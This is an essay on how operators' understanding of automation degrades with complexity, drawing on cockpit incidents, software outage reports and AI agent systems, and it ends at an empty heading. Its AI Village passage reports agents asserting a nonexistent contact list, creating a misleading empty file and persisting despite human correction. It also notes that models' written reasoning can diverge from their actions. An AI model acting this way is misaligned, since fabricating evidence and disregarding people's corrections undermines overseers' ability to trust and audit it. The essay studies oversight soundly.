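# Complex Automation and Operators' Ability to Understand and Audit It

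## What operators believe about automation and what it does

Automation is machinery or software that carries out a task, including choices within the task, without a person performing each step. For example, a householder sets the temperature on a thermostat, which then switches the furnace on and off. An airliner's autopilot is a larger example. The operator is the person who runs an automated system and answers for its results, whether or not that person built it. A householder is the operator of a thermostat, and an engineer on call for a website is the operator of the software that installs updates on its servers.

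Operators rarely know exactly how their automation works, and they usually don't need to, but their beliefs about it must be good enough to act on. Those beliefs tend to become less accurate as the automation grows more complex. This matters while the system runs, because an operator who expects the wrong thing may give the wrong command, and after a failure, when someone has to establish what the system did. The evidence on both problems comes from aircraft cockpits, fleets of servers, securities trading, accounting systems and AI agents (systems that use an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools). Much of the vocabulary comes from cockpits, where researchers began observing pilots' work with computerised flight controls in the 1980s.

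### Mental models, surprises and modes

A mental model is a person's working belief about how a system behaves, which they use to predict the system and interpret what it shows. In *When mental models grow (c)old*, Bremer gives the example of someone who pushes the panel of an automatic revolving door to speed it up, as they would with a manual door, and so triggers the safety mechanism that stops it. Bremer adds that people want a mental model that works for their purposes, and accept gaps and technical errors to get one.

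Thermostats show how large those errors can be. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed householders in Michigan and found two rival models. Some people believed, roughly correctly, that the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Others thought the dial worked like a valve, so that a higher setting would make heat flow faster. One man compared it to the gas pedal of a car. The furnaces ran at a single constant speed, so the valve model was wrong, but Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held it. He also thought it might serve them quite well from day to day. However, people who hold it will wrongly expect a cold house to warm up sooner if they turn the dial far past the temperature they want.

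A good mental model can leave out a great deal. Pilots, according to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, can ignore the engineering details but must know how the system interacts with its environment.

An automation surprise occurs when automation behaves differently from what its operator expected. Bremer describes a study in which a smart heating system warmed a room ahead of schedule so that it would be comfortable when the occupants needed it. Nine of the fourteen participants responded by trying to lower the target temperature. In a house, the result of such a misunderstanding is some wasted gas.

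The consequences can be much more serious in an aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked airline pilots for incidents in which the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route, had surprised them. In one, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, but it stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they did start down, the computer descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The pilots' account mentions no broken part, and the computer was still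 using the 31,000-foot cruise altitude that the crew had forgotten about.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do. They also observed that pilots generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from their displays. For example, the aircraft may fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time left to recover.

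Many of these surprises involve modes. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input. Caps lock switches a keyboard between two modes, and typing a password without noticing that it is on is a mode error. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same on that display as a descent at 2.5 degrees, though the two are very different instructions.

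Modes are harder to follow when the system changes them without a direct command from the operator, which is called an indirect mode change. In the aircraft that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, selecting a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target altitude also activated a mode called open descent. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the computer ignores altitude limits programmed earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the previous target, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

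### The line of representation

People who run large software systems cannot physically feel what the system is doing, as pilots can when an aircraft fails to descend. The 2017 STELLA report gives the clearest account of the software operators' position. SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, published it after about twenty people met in New York to review failures that their teams had caught before they became outages.

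A horizontal line divides the report's central diagram. The people who build, watch and repair the system are above it, and the code, servers and databases are below it, along with the tools for deploying and monitoring them. The line consists of screens, keyboards and mice. The report calls it the line of representation because only representations cross it, with people receiving text and graphs and sending typed commands and clicks. Nobody sees or touches the running software, so an engineer who restarts a server types a command, reads a few lines of text, and infers from them that the server has restarted.

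Engineers use a mental model to infer everything they believe about the system. They rely on it to interpret a graph that has gone flat, which could mean no traffic or a dead monitoring tool, and to predict the effect of their next command. According to SNAFUcatchers, such models are sure to be incomplete and partly wrong, they go stale quickly as the software changes, and their flaws are the most common reason a technical system surprises its operators. Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in complex systems, restated the argument in ACM Queue in 2019, saying that a model cannot be both complete and up to date. He was building on Woods' theorem, which holds that any one person's model rapidly loses accuracy as a system becomes more complex.

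The line also affects anyone who examines the system later. Outside examiners also work through representations, usually fewer than operators have, and they lack the months of daily contact that keep an operator's mental model roughly current.

### Three questions from the cockpit

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced "glass cockpit" aircraft, with computer screens in place of many of the old dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and errors. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener summed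 up what he had heard as the three most common questions in such cockpits, which Sarter and Woods repeat. Pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing at that moment, the reason for something it had just done, and what to expect from it next.

Pilots ask all three questions in flight. Two of them, "What is it doing?" and "What will it do next?", test whether a pilot understands the automation while it is operating. A pilot has to know which mode is active and which altitude the computer is aiming for, and has to anticipate the next change. Everyone can see when such an answer is wrong, as when a pilot says the aircraft will level off and it does not. An instructor can pause a simulator and ask the crew either question, as researchers have done in experiments with pilots.

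"Why did it do that?" is a question about the past. In flight, the crew often has to put off answering it because they must first get the aircraft where it should be. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, also about the past, which is how the crew got into the present mode. After the flight, people who were not there, including auditors, take up such questions.

An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria, done by someone who is not responsible for the system's results and using evidence they can check. A shop carries out a small audit when somebody other than the cashier counts the till against the receipts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a similar definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*. It requires a systematic and independent process, evidence, and an objective judgment of how far the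 criteria are met. An independent auditor can still come from inside the organization, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) include internal audits, termed first-party, as well as audits of suppliers and certification by third parties. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter arrangement for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information check the companies' safety claims for themselves.

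An auditor who asks why a system did something cannot rely on the operator's explanation alone, even a sincere one, because it comes from the operator's mental model, which may be what was wrong.

### Using, predicting and proving

People often say they "understand" a system when they mean only that they can use it, predict it, or prove what it did. The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 shows that someone can have one of these abilities without the others.

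The crew of a Boeing 737 MAX did not know that its flight control software included MCAS, a program that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. False readings from a sensor on the left side set MCAS off repeatedly. Barshi, Degani and colleagues recount in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 successive activations, each time using a thumb switch on the control yoke to bring the stabiliser back. They suspect that he was not completely conscious of doing it. For a while he used the system well, though he could not predict it or show anyone what it was doing. When he handed over the controls, the first officer did not correct enough with the switch, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

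On this aircraft, pulling back the control column would stop a nose-down movement of the stabiliser if a faulty autopilot had caused it, but not if MCAS had. Designers who knew this rule could predict the result, but to a pilot who could not tell which program was at work, the same action would seem to succeed or fail at random. Knowing the rule does not by itself enable anyone to fly the aircraft or establish what happened on a particular flight, which depended on a bad sensor and on when the crew raised the flaps.

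Investigators proved what had happened by reconstructing the flight afterwards, which required no skill at the controls. Someone can count 21 nose-down movements in a recording without knowing the rule that produced them, and so be unable to predict when the next would come. The evidence was also incomplete. The published voice transcript contains no command to raise the flaps the final time, although somebody raised them, and what the captain believed must still be inferred.

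The three abilities support one another. Investigators who know a system's design can interpret its recordings better, and an operator who can predict a system will usually handle it better when something goes wrong. But evidence that people have one ability is weak evidence that they have the others. Years of trouble-free operation show that people can use a system under the conditions they have met so far. Sarter and Woods found that pilots who could make the flight management system work could not always explain why their input had produced the result they wanted.

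### Two sources of opacity

Automation can be hard to understand because one of its parts is unreadable. The standard example is a neural network, the kind of program inside today's AI models. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which a training process adjusts without a programmer writing them. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to state the rule the network used to turn down a loan application. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network respond to, but this explains far less than ordinary program code, where each step is written out.

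A system can also be opaque when every part is readable but nobody can follow how the parts interact. This is common in software operations. Software systems still surprise the people who repair them, even though, as Cook points out, those people can read the source code and query running processes almost in real time. He knows of no other field with so much detail available for troubleshooting.

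One case in the STELLA report began when engineers wanted a single new server for testing. The build failed because the stored version of Apache, a widely used web server program, did not work with one of the new applications. So they edited the "recipe", a readable file of instructions for setting up servers, to force the newest version. A routine process that checked for changes every ten minutes found the new recipe and began installing that version on several hundred servers, where it failed to start. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the team lost them when it needed them. The site kept running on a few servers that still had the old version because their own update process happened to be broken.

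Anyone on that team could have read the recipe and looked up the update schedule, but they had not connected the two. They believed that installing one server could not affect the rest, and they could not have learned otherwise from any single file.

The remedy for opacity depends on its type. The operator of a neural network has to learn its behaviour mainly by testing it on many inputs, because reading more code will not help. In the server fleet, testing each part alone would have missed the problem, and the useful evidence is a record that follows one change through everything it affects. AI agents can need both the testing and the record. Brundage and colleagues expect that AI systems will increasingly consist of several models working together on complex problems, and that their solutions will be hard to understand even for someone who can read the models' reasoning traces, the text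 each model writes while it works.

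## Why more complex automation is harder to understand

The engineers at the STELLA workshop were experts who ran their systems every day, yet they were still surprised by them. Their report, which David Woods supervised, opens with Woods' theorem, which is that as a system grows more complex, any single agent's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. The agent can be a person or software, as technologist Adrian Colyer points out in a 2020 blog post on *STELLA*.

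Woods' theorem is an unproven generalisation from cases. A proof would need definitions of complexity and accuracy, which SNAFUcatchers do not give. The cases are also a skewed sample, because researchers study surprises far more often than ordinary days when operators predict a system correctly. So nobody can use the theorem to estimate how fast a mental model loses accuracy, or how much accuracy a particular job requires. The cases are more useful for showing how understanding fails, and several of the causes lie in the systems themselves.

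### Combinations

A machine with ten independent on/off settings has 1,024 possible states, because each setting doubles the number (n settings give 2ⁿ states). Twenty settings give 1,048,576 states and thirty give about 1.07 billion. An engineer who tested one state every second would need 12 days to test every state of a machine with twenty settings and 34 years for one with thirty. The same arithmetic applies to components that can each be working or broken.

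The number of possible links between components grows more slowly than this, but still faster than the number of components. There are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs among n components, so 100 components have 4,950. The tenth component adds nine possible pairs and the hundredth adds 99. Colyer concludes that a new component can be as easy to build and understand as all the others, yet add more to the difficulty of the whole system than any earlier component did. He suggests that teams think in terms of a "complexity budget", though he admits the idea is hard to act on.

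These counts are upper limits. If each of thirty settings affects only its own part of the system, an engineer can test each one on and off in 60 tests. If settings interact only in pairs, there are 435 pairs with four combinations each, and testing all 1,740 takes 29 minutes at one a second. But an engineer can use these shortcuts only if someone knows which settings affect one another, and operators often don't know this.

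Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude with one aircraft flight management system. They also found three ways to activate open descent, the mode involved in the Bangalore crash. A pilot could pull the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, pull the speed knob while a mode called expedite was active, or select a lower altitude when the aircraft was close to its previous target. A pilot therefore had to keep track of the active mode to know what pulling the speed knob would do. Pilots with less experience of automated cockpits tended to rely on a single mode most of the time, even where another would have worked better.

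### Coupling and dark debt

Two parts of a system are coupled when a change or fault in one affects the other. Designers create some couplings on purpose, while others arise because parts share a resource. Colyer notes that if component A communicates only with B, and B only with C, A and C may still interfere with each other by using the same disk or network.

The Apache failure, in which an installation meant for one test server spread to several hundred, involved several dependencies at once. After the engineers edited the recipe for setting up servers, a default setting applied the upgrade to the whole fleet. The update process worked through the servers in stages, ten minutes apart, to avoid overloading the system. The site therefore lost servers gradually, and the team had to judge how many more it could lose and keep running while they diagnosed the problem without some of their monitoring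 tools. They noticed the trouble quickly and restarted Apache, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. The site stayed up because a few servers had a broken update process and did not receive the upgrade. An inspector checking the fleet a week earlier would probably have listed those servers as defects to correct.

In a second case from the workshop, a normally reliable system was starting very slowly, and even simple commands on its main server took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual in any of the servers or the network. They switched to a backup server, which soon slowed down as well. The cause was Logstash, a downstream program that processes log records (time-ordered records of events in a system). It had begun to accept records only occasionally, so unsent records filled a buffer on the main server and the server's own logging stalled.

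The stalled logging mattered more than it normally would because the company had installed a program that recorded every command its operators typed, partly to give auditors a detailed trail. Each command had to wait until this program stopped trying to write to the stalled log. This also slowed the engineers' diagnostic commands, and each one added to the backlog. The engineers considered a cause further down the chain only late in the response, and stopping Logstash solved the problem.

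SNAFUcatchers calls a part that provides a function and also depends on it a "strange loop", as the logging did here. All three failures at the workshop involved one. One participant proposed a broader term, "dark debt", for faults that exist only in the interactions between parts. The name plays on "technical debt", the later work created by shortcuts that programmers take knowingly. Programmers can see technical debt in the code and remove it by rewriting. Examining the parts separately does not reveal dark debt, and people learn of it through a failure. In the workshop's cases, the weaknesses had been present for weeks or months before a minor event triggered them.

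SNAFUcatchers conclude that dark debt has no specific countermeasure. They expect critics to reply that good design, code review and testing would prevent it, and answer that the companies were already using such methods. This shows that the methods miss some faults, but not how many they catch. Calling the fault in the Apache case invisible is also an exaggeration, since anyone could have found the connection by asking which other servers used the recipe. Operators can also limit the harm from a connection they don't know about. If the update process had stopped when Apache failed to start on the first few servers, the rest would have kept running.

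### Weak feedback

An operator can also miss a simple connection if nothing draws attention to it. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gives an example from aviation in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. By then the crew did not have enough time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

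On another flight, fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot was compensating for the difference in weight. The second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel even though all three engines were drawing from number 2. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin and then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The autopilot moves the same controls that the pilots use, so this sign of the problem had been visible to everyone in the cockpit. When Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the second officer again missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the incident report.

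In both cases the data were available, but too faint for people busy with other things to notice. Data can also be hard to use because they are in several places. According to Sarter and Woods, one spot on the display could show the active mode in early cockpit automation. Later systems had separate modes for separate functions and spread the indications over several displays, each showing only part of the information. The pilot has to combine these indications to work out what the aircraft will do next.

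Software operators sometimes receive false feedback. In the remaining case from the STELLA workshop, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test their software stopped responding. The team working on the problem eventually suspected a message server hosted by an outside company. The control panel showed the server as healthy, and the provider told the team it was fine. The team moved to a new message server anyway, and the service recovered.

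According to Norman, these gaps exist because the automation itself does not need the feedback. A designer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level is finished once the device does so. Making it also show the crew how hard it is working takes extra effort, which seems unnecessary until something fails.

### Change

Operators' correct beliefs can also become wrong when the system changes. Stopping all changes would not solve this. SNAFUcatchers estimate that without continuous work by engineers, many internet platforms would stop running within days, most within weeks and all within a year.

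Even changes meant to simplify a system can temporarily give operators more to understand. In Surfing Complexity's *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about outages, strongly recommends replacing old technology step by step. But until the last step, operators have to run the old and new systems side by side, and the combination is more complex than either one. Each successful step also makes them more confident, although the next may affect a part of the system with different risks.

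People can fail to notice a gradual change. SNAFUcatchers describe a site whose engineers used automation to update it up to twenty times a day. Over several years the automation had become so reliable that they treated site failures as ordinary events they could fix at once with another update. Then routine maintenance introduced a fault that could have stopped the automation from updating the site at all. People in the organisation realised, with some shock, that this would be a worse emergency than an outage. They knew how the automation worked, but hadn't noticed how much had come to depend on it over the years.

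### Learned components

An operator who is unsure how conventional software will behave can in principle look up the rule. For example, developers of a flight management system write down the conditions under which open descent becomes active, even if few pilots read them. A component that has learned its behaviour from data has no such written rules to consult.

The difference is greatest in AI agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) separates software that executes a policy from software that generates one. A policy maps what the system observes to what it does. Foster's example of the first, older kind is a program in Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. The program compares the actual state of the servers with the desired state and applies corrections that a developer chose in advance. An AI agent starts from a goal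 stated in ordinary language and produces a course of action that did not exist beforehand.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, illustrates the consequences with an imaginary travel assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that doesn't mention the departure airport or ticket class. A second agent, which makes the bookings, assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Nobody had written a rule about executives, and an operator who read the agent's instructions beforehand would have found nothing wrong. The assumption would usually have been correct.

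Testing a learned component is also less conclusive than testing ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs. Language models choose each word partly at random from a range of likely ones. One successful test therefore shows that the model can respond correctly, but estimating how often it does takes many tests. Hochstein points out that developers add this randomness deliberately because people prefer the results, and he expects it to remain.

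Operators can still know some of an agent's limits. Foster notes that an agent can act only within its permissions, interfaces and computing resources, which people can set and read in advance. The travel agent's operator may be unable to predict which ticket the agent will buy, but can know that the company's payment system will reject any purchase above a fixed price.

### Several AI agents on one task

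When several agents share a task, each one's output becomes part of another's input. The group's decision may then be spread across a series of messages and files, with no single agent's instructions or reasoning trace containing all of it. Complete logs would help, but they would not remove what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, where a harmful result can come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step for an investigator to find.

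One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an exported mailing list of 93 people. Agents that later found the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

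This case has a clear starting point, o3's false statement, but the four days also depended on the empty file, the agents' stored memories and how the agents responded to each other. Someone who read only the record of an agent that joined the search late would see a sensible attempt to find a file's missing contents.

Agents may not correct one another as operators might hope, and agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different companies may help, but the group in the AI Village already had such a mix.

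### Better feedback, simpler systems or more complexity

People who study these failures disagree about the remedy. Norman argued that automation was not to blame, and cited a crash that did not involve it. In 1979 a commuter aircraft approached a Cape Cod airport too low. The first officer told the captain, who did not answer. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead, but he answered people so rarely that his silence did not seem strange. In Norman's view, nothing kept the crew informed on either this flight or the 747.

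Norman then asked readers to imagine that the captain of the 747 had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the engine weakened, the first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more. Norman wanted automation to provide this kind of running commentary. Without it, he thought, current systems were at the worst possible level of intelligence, because they could take over the work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He suggested making them either more or less intelligent. He later said that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

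Norman's cases make a good argument that poor feedback can defeat a competent crew, but they do not show that good feedback would be enough, because operators also need a mental model to interpret it. A message that MCAS had activated would have meant little to the Lion Air crew, who did not know MCAS existed. Too many messages can also burden operators, and Norman complained about the number of alarms in modern equipment. He acknowledged that any competent programmer could write a warning for a turned control wheel, but said nobody knew how to make automation recognise unforeseen anomalies and mention them tactfully. Today's AI agents can comment on almost anything they do, but Reid and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the strategy it acts on, so operators have to check the comments too.

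Other researchers favour simpler systems that need less explanation. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, but recognise that designers face pressure to do the opposite because different customers want different features and the most efficient way to fly varies with the circumstances. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether a fixed sequence of steps, with a language model doing some of them, would work instead of an autonomous agent.

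Hochstein doubts that simplification can go very far, based on a result by W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who studied control in machines and living things. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose that a machine faces 30 kinds of disturbance, that its controller has five possible responses, and that any two disturbances given the same response lead to different results. Each response can then produce the one result the operator wants for at most one disturbance. Five responses can therefore correct at most five disturbances, and correcting all 30 takes 30 responses. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different results. Ashby's law has a proof, unlike Woods' theorem. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby (1958) connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about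 how much error a correction channel can remove.

In Surfing Complexity's *Ashby taught us we have to fight fire with fire* (2026), Hochstein draws the practical conclusion that a system has to be more complex to cope with more situations. The post compares the Sopwith Camel, a First World War fighter, with the Boeing 787. The Camel was far simpler, yet almost as many of its pilots died in training as in combat. The comparison is weak evidence, because a century of progress in pilot training and air traffic control also separates the two aircraft.

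In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein acknowledges that the added complexity has drawbacks. One of the examples is autoscaling, which adds computing capacity to a service when traffic rises. Operators no longer have to do this by hand, but they have another control system to understand. In a GitHub outage, the autoscaling rules measured the load on a service but not the load on a helper program that handled its network traffic, so they did not add the capacity the helper needed when it reached its limit.

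Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses, so it doesn't justify keeping a mode that no flight requires. The responses can come from people as well as machinery, and an organisation can reduce the number of situations that its automation has to face. Some of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted do this by restricting their customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, such as extracting information from documents. As a result, these agents can solve fewer problems.

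Another answer Hochstein gives to people who want to remove unnecessary complexity is that teams never have enough time. *Why this stuff is hard*, the slides for a talk, calls this "Finite resources". That may well be true of most companies, but it reflects their priorities and does not follow from Ashby's law. A company can decide to make the time if misunderstanding its system would have serious consequences.

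### When hiding complexity helps

Designers often try to avoid the choice by keeping the complexity and hiding it, which can work very well. Hochstein gives the example of a spin lock, code that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. In the obvious version, which is only a few lines long, the program loops until the lock is free and then takes it. On a modern processor, two parts of the program can find the lock free at the same moment and both take it, and the waiting wastes computing power. A version that deals with these problems is many times longer and depends on the operating system. Once an expert has written and tested it, other programmers can use it without knowing how it works.

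Hiding part of a system helps as long as that part works in every situation its users encounter and nobody has to step in and operate it. The 747's autopilot met both conditions until it reached its limit, and then the crew immediately needed to know about the engine. Engineers at the STELLA company could safely ignore the log-processing program until a full buffer connected it to every command they typed. In both cases, operators had to learn about the hidden part during an emergency.

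Designers can reduce this risk by making the hidden part signal when it approaches a limit or lacks something it needs. In the travel assistant example, Reid and colleagues replace the free-text request with a form that has a field for the departure airport. If the field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. The operator still doesn't have to understand the agent's reasoning, but the omission is caught before anyone buys a ticket.

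Such a signal covers only the problems that a designer thought of. For other problems, operators need some way to inspect the underlying system. When dealing with their failures, the engineers at the workshop relied heavily on basic typed commands and searched the logs directly, even though they had sophisticated monitoring tools. SNAFUcatchers report that the engineers treated those tools as indirect, or even opaque, by comparison.

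## Testing how well operators can predict the system

Operators usually discover that their mental model is wrong when the system surprises them. They can find out earlier if someone describes a situation, asks them to predict what the system will do, and then shows them the result. Someone could have asked the engineers in the Apache case what would happen to the other servers in the next hour if they edited the recipe to set up one test server. Anyone who answered "nothing" would have revealed the misunderstanding without breaking anything.

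### Designing and scoring a test

The tester needs a set of situations, some routine and some unusual, and a record of what the system does in each. The surest way to get that record is to run the system itself in a simulator or a test copy. Incident reports are a good source of unusual situations, and model checking, a computer search of the design, can supply more.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, reviewed 558 automation-related reports filed by airline crews in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation surprised the pilots. Of these surprises, 55% came during arrival and approach and 13% during cruise. Pilots' own actions triggered 140 of the 213 events with an identifiable trigger, and in 73 of those the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. An airline's test should therefore include changes of plan near the destination.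 The reports cannot show how often surprises happen, because pilots choose what to report and cannot report surprises they did not notice.

Operators should commit to an answer before they see the result, because afterwards it is easy to believe they expected it. They should also state how confident they are, because an operator who is certain of a wrong belief is probably less likely to check it before acting than one who has some doubt.

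Suppose 12 operators each answer ten routine and ten unusual questions. They get 108 of the 120 routine answers right (90%) and 42 of the 120 unusual ones (35%). Their overall score of 62.5% doesn't show this difference, and it also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 19 routine questions for every unusual one, operators with the same accuracy on each type would score about 87%.

Now suppose the operators' average stated confidence on the unusual questions was 80%. They answered 35% of those questions correctly, so they were overconfident by 45 percentage points.

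Whether 35% is better than guessing depends on the number of possible answers. With four options, guessing would score 25%, so the operators know a little. With two options, guessing would score 50%, so a score of 35% suggests that many operators share a wrong belief. It also helps to check which operators got which questions right. If nearly everyone answered the same three or four questions correctly and failed the rest, the whole team probably lacks the same piece of knowledge. If four operators got almost everything right, the others could learn from them.

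### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods ran a test of this kind, using a simulated flight built around problems that pilots had already described to them. Of the twenty airline pilots who took part, fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft.

Each pilot flew for 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator designed for teaching the flight management system. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did on a prepared sheet. The researchers asked most of their questions during quiet parts of the flight, without pausing the simulation, so that pilots had to apply their knowledge to the current situation.

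Fewer than 30% of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, joining a course, programming a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. More than 70% showed deficiencies in each of seven other tasks.

One of the seven tasks was to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power automatically, and on this aircraft pilots could not override it by hand below 64 knots. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. The autothrottle would then have pushed the throttles forward again. Only four said immediately that they would disconnect it, and one of them thought of this as standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed on.

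The pilots also had trouble with these tasks:

- **Predicting the mode indications during takeoff.** Five expected both of the relevant indications, 12 expected only one, and three could not predict any.
- **Knowing when go-around mode becomes available.** This mode takes the aircraft back up from an abandoned landing. Five pilots remembered the altitude, which was 2,000 feet.
- **Leaving approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to the runway's radio beams.** Three knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none.
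- **Explaining how the computer controls speed in two types of programmed descent.** Nine knew this for one type and eight for the other.
- **Saying where each type of descent ends.** Twelve knew for one type and nine for the other.
- **Describing what happens if the glideslope fails.** The glideslope is the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. About 54% knew the consequences above 1,500 feet, and 15% knew them below it.

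Some of these figures suggest a failure rate below 70%, but Sarter and Woods appear to have counted a pilot as deficient for missing any part of a task. The glideslope percentages also fit a group of 13 better than a group of 20, so some pilots may not have answered that question. The abandoned takeoff is the clearest result, because the instructor asked for a specific action and 16 of 20 pilots left out the critical step.

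When the glideslope signal failed during the flight, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display from which the indication had disappeared. Norman criticized this kind of weak feedback. Tests should therefore include unannounced events, because an operator who can explain a failure may still not notice it.

Experience made a major difference in only three tasks. All six trainees had difficulty using the computer's navigation mode to join a course leading away from a radio beacon, compared with half of the experienced pilots. None of the trainees knew what would happen if they asked for too steep a climb, while nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. Five of the six trainees could not program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, a task that gave the experienced pilots no trouble. Five trainees also entered a new target and forgot to activate the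 mode that would use it at least once, compared with two of the experienced pilots.

So experience had taught pilots a good deal about manoeuvres they flew often, but much less about situations they rarely met. The study had only six trainees, so it could have missed moderate differences on the other tasks. Its failure rates are also a poor guide to ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods selected situations they expected to cause trouble.

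### Explaining five surprises

In a larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested whether pilots could explain surprises after the fact. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which automation did something unexpected without malfunctioning, and asked them to list as many possible causes as they could. The questionnaire had two versions with three events each, and one event appeared in both. They discarded 24 questionnaires as unclear or incomplete and analysed the other 178.

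The researchers accepted an explanation if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not say how that cause produced the behaviour. They did not accept a suggested fix without the reason. The table shows how many pilots gave only acceptable explanations and how many gave none. The rest gave a mixture.

| Event | What the aircraft did | All acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer intercept | Flew through the radio beam marking the runway's centreline, then tried to rejoin it from the other side | 74 of 89 (83.1%) | 9.0% |
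| Altitude capture | Kept climbing after the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | 44 of 89 (49.4%) | 41.6% |
| Takeoff default | Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | 86 of 178 (48.3%) | 32.0% |
| Runway change | Stayed on its heading and did not join the approach to the new runway | 26 of 89 (29.2%) | 58.4% |
| Programmed descent | Missed altitude restrictions that the pilot had entered correctly | 19 of 89 (21.3%) | 60.7% |

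The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%. Those numbers appear to be counts of pilots mistaken for percentages, since 19 pilots gave only acceptable explanations for the programmed descent and 86 did so for the takeoff. The correct range is 21% to 83%.

Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. They point out that a pilot flying by hand at the same speed and angle would also overshoot in the localizer event. The takeoff and altitude events depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flight. In the takeoff event, for example, the automation would not turn the aircraft until it reached a certain altitude, which most aircraft neither display nor let the crew adjust. The last two events depend on calculations and stored data inside the flight management computer.

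This is a sensible account of the five events, but the researchers ranked the events by complexity in their discussion, when they already knew the scores. The harder events may also have been less familiar, or airlines may have covered them less in training. A better test would use more than five events and have people who had not seen the scores rank them, perhaps by counting the conditions that determine what the aircraft does. The results do show that pilots who can explain one surprise often cannot explain another, so a single score for "understanding the automation" would mislead an airline.

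The pilots had between 205 and 20,500 hours of flying experience, but their hours, years, rank and source of automation training did not predict how well they did. Pilots with more experience in automated aircraft did slightly worse, though this could easily be chance. Mauro and colleagues want training to cover how each mode works, including what it controls and which targets it follows, as well as the procedures for using it.

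### Overconfidence

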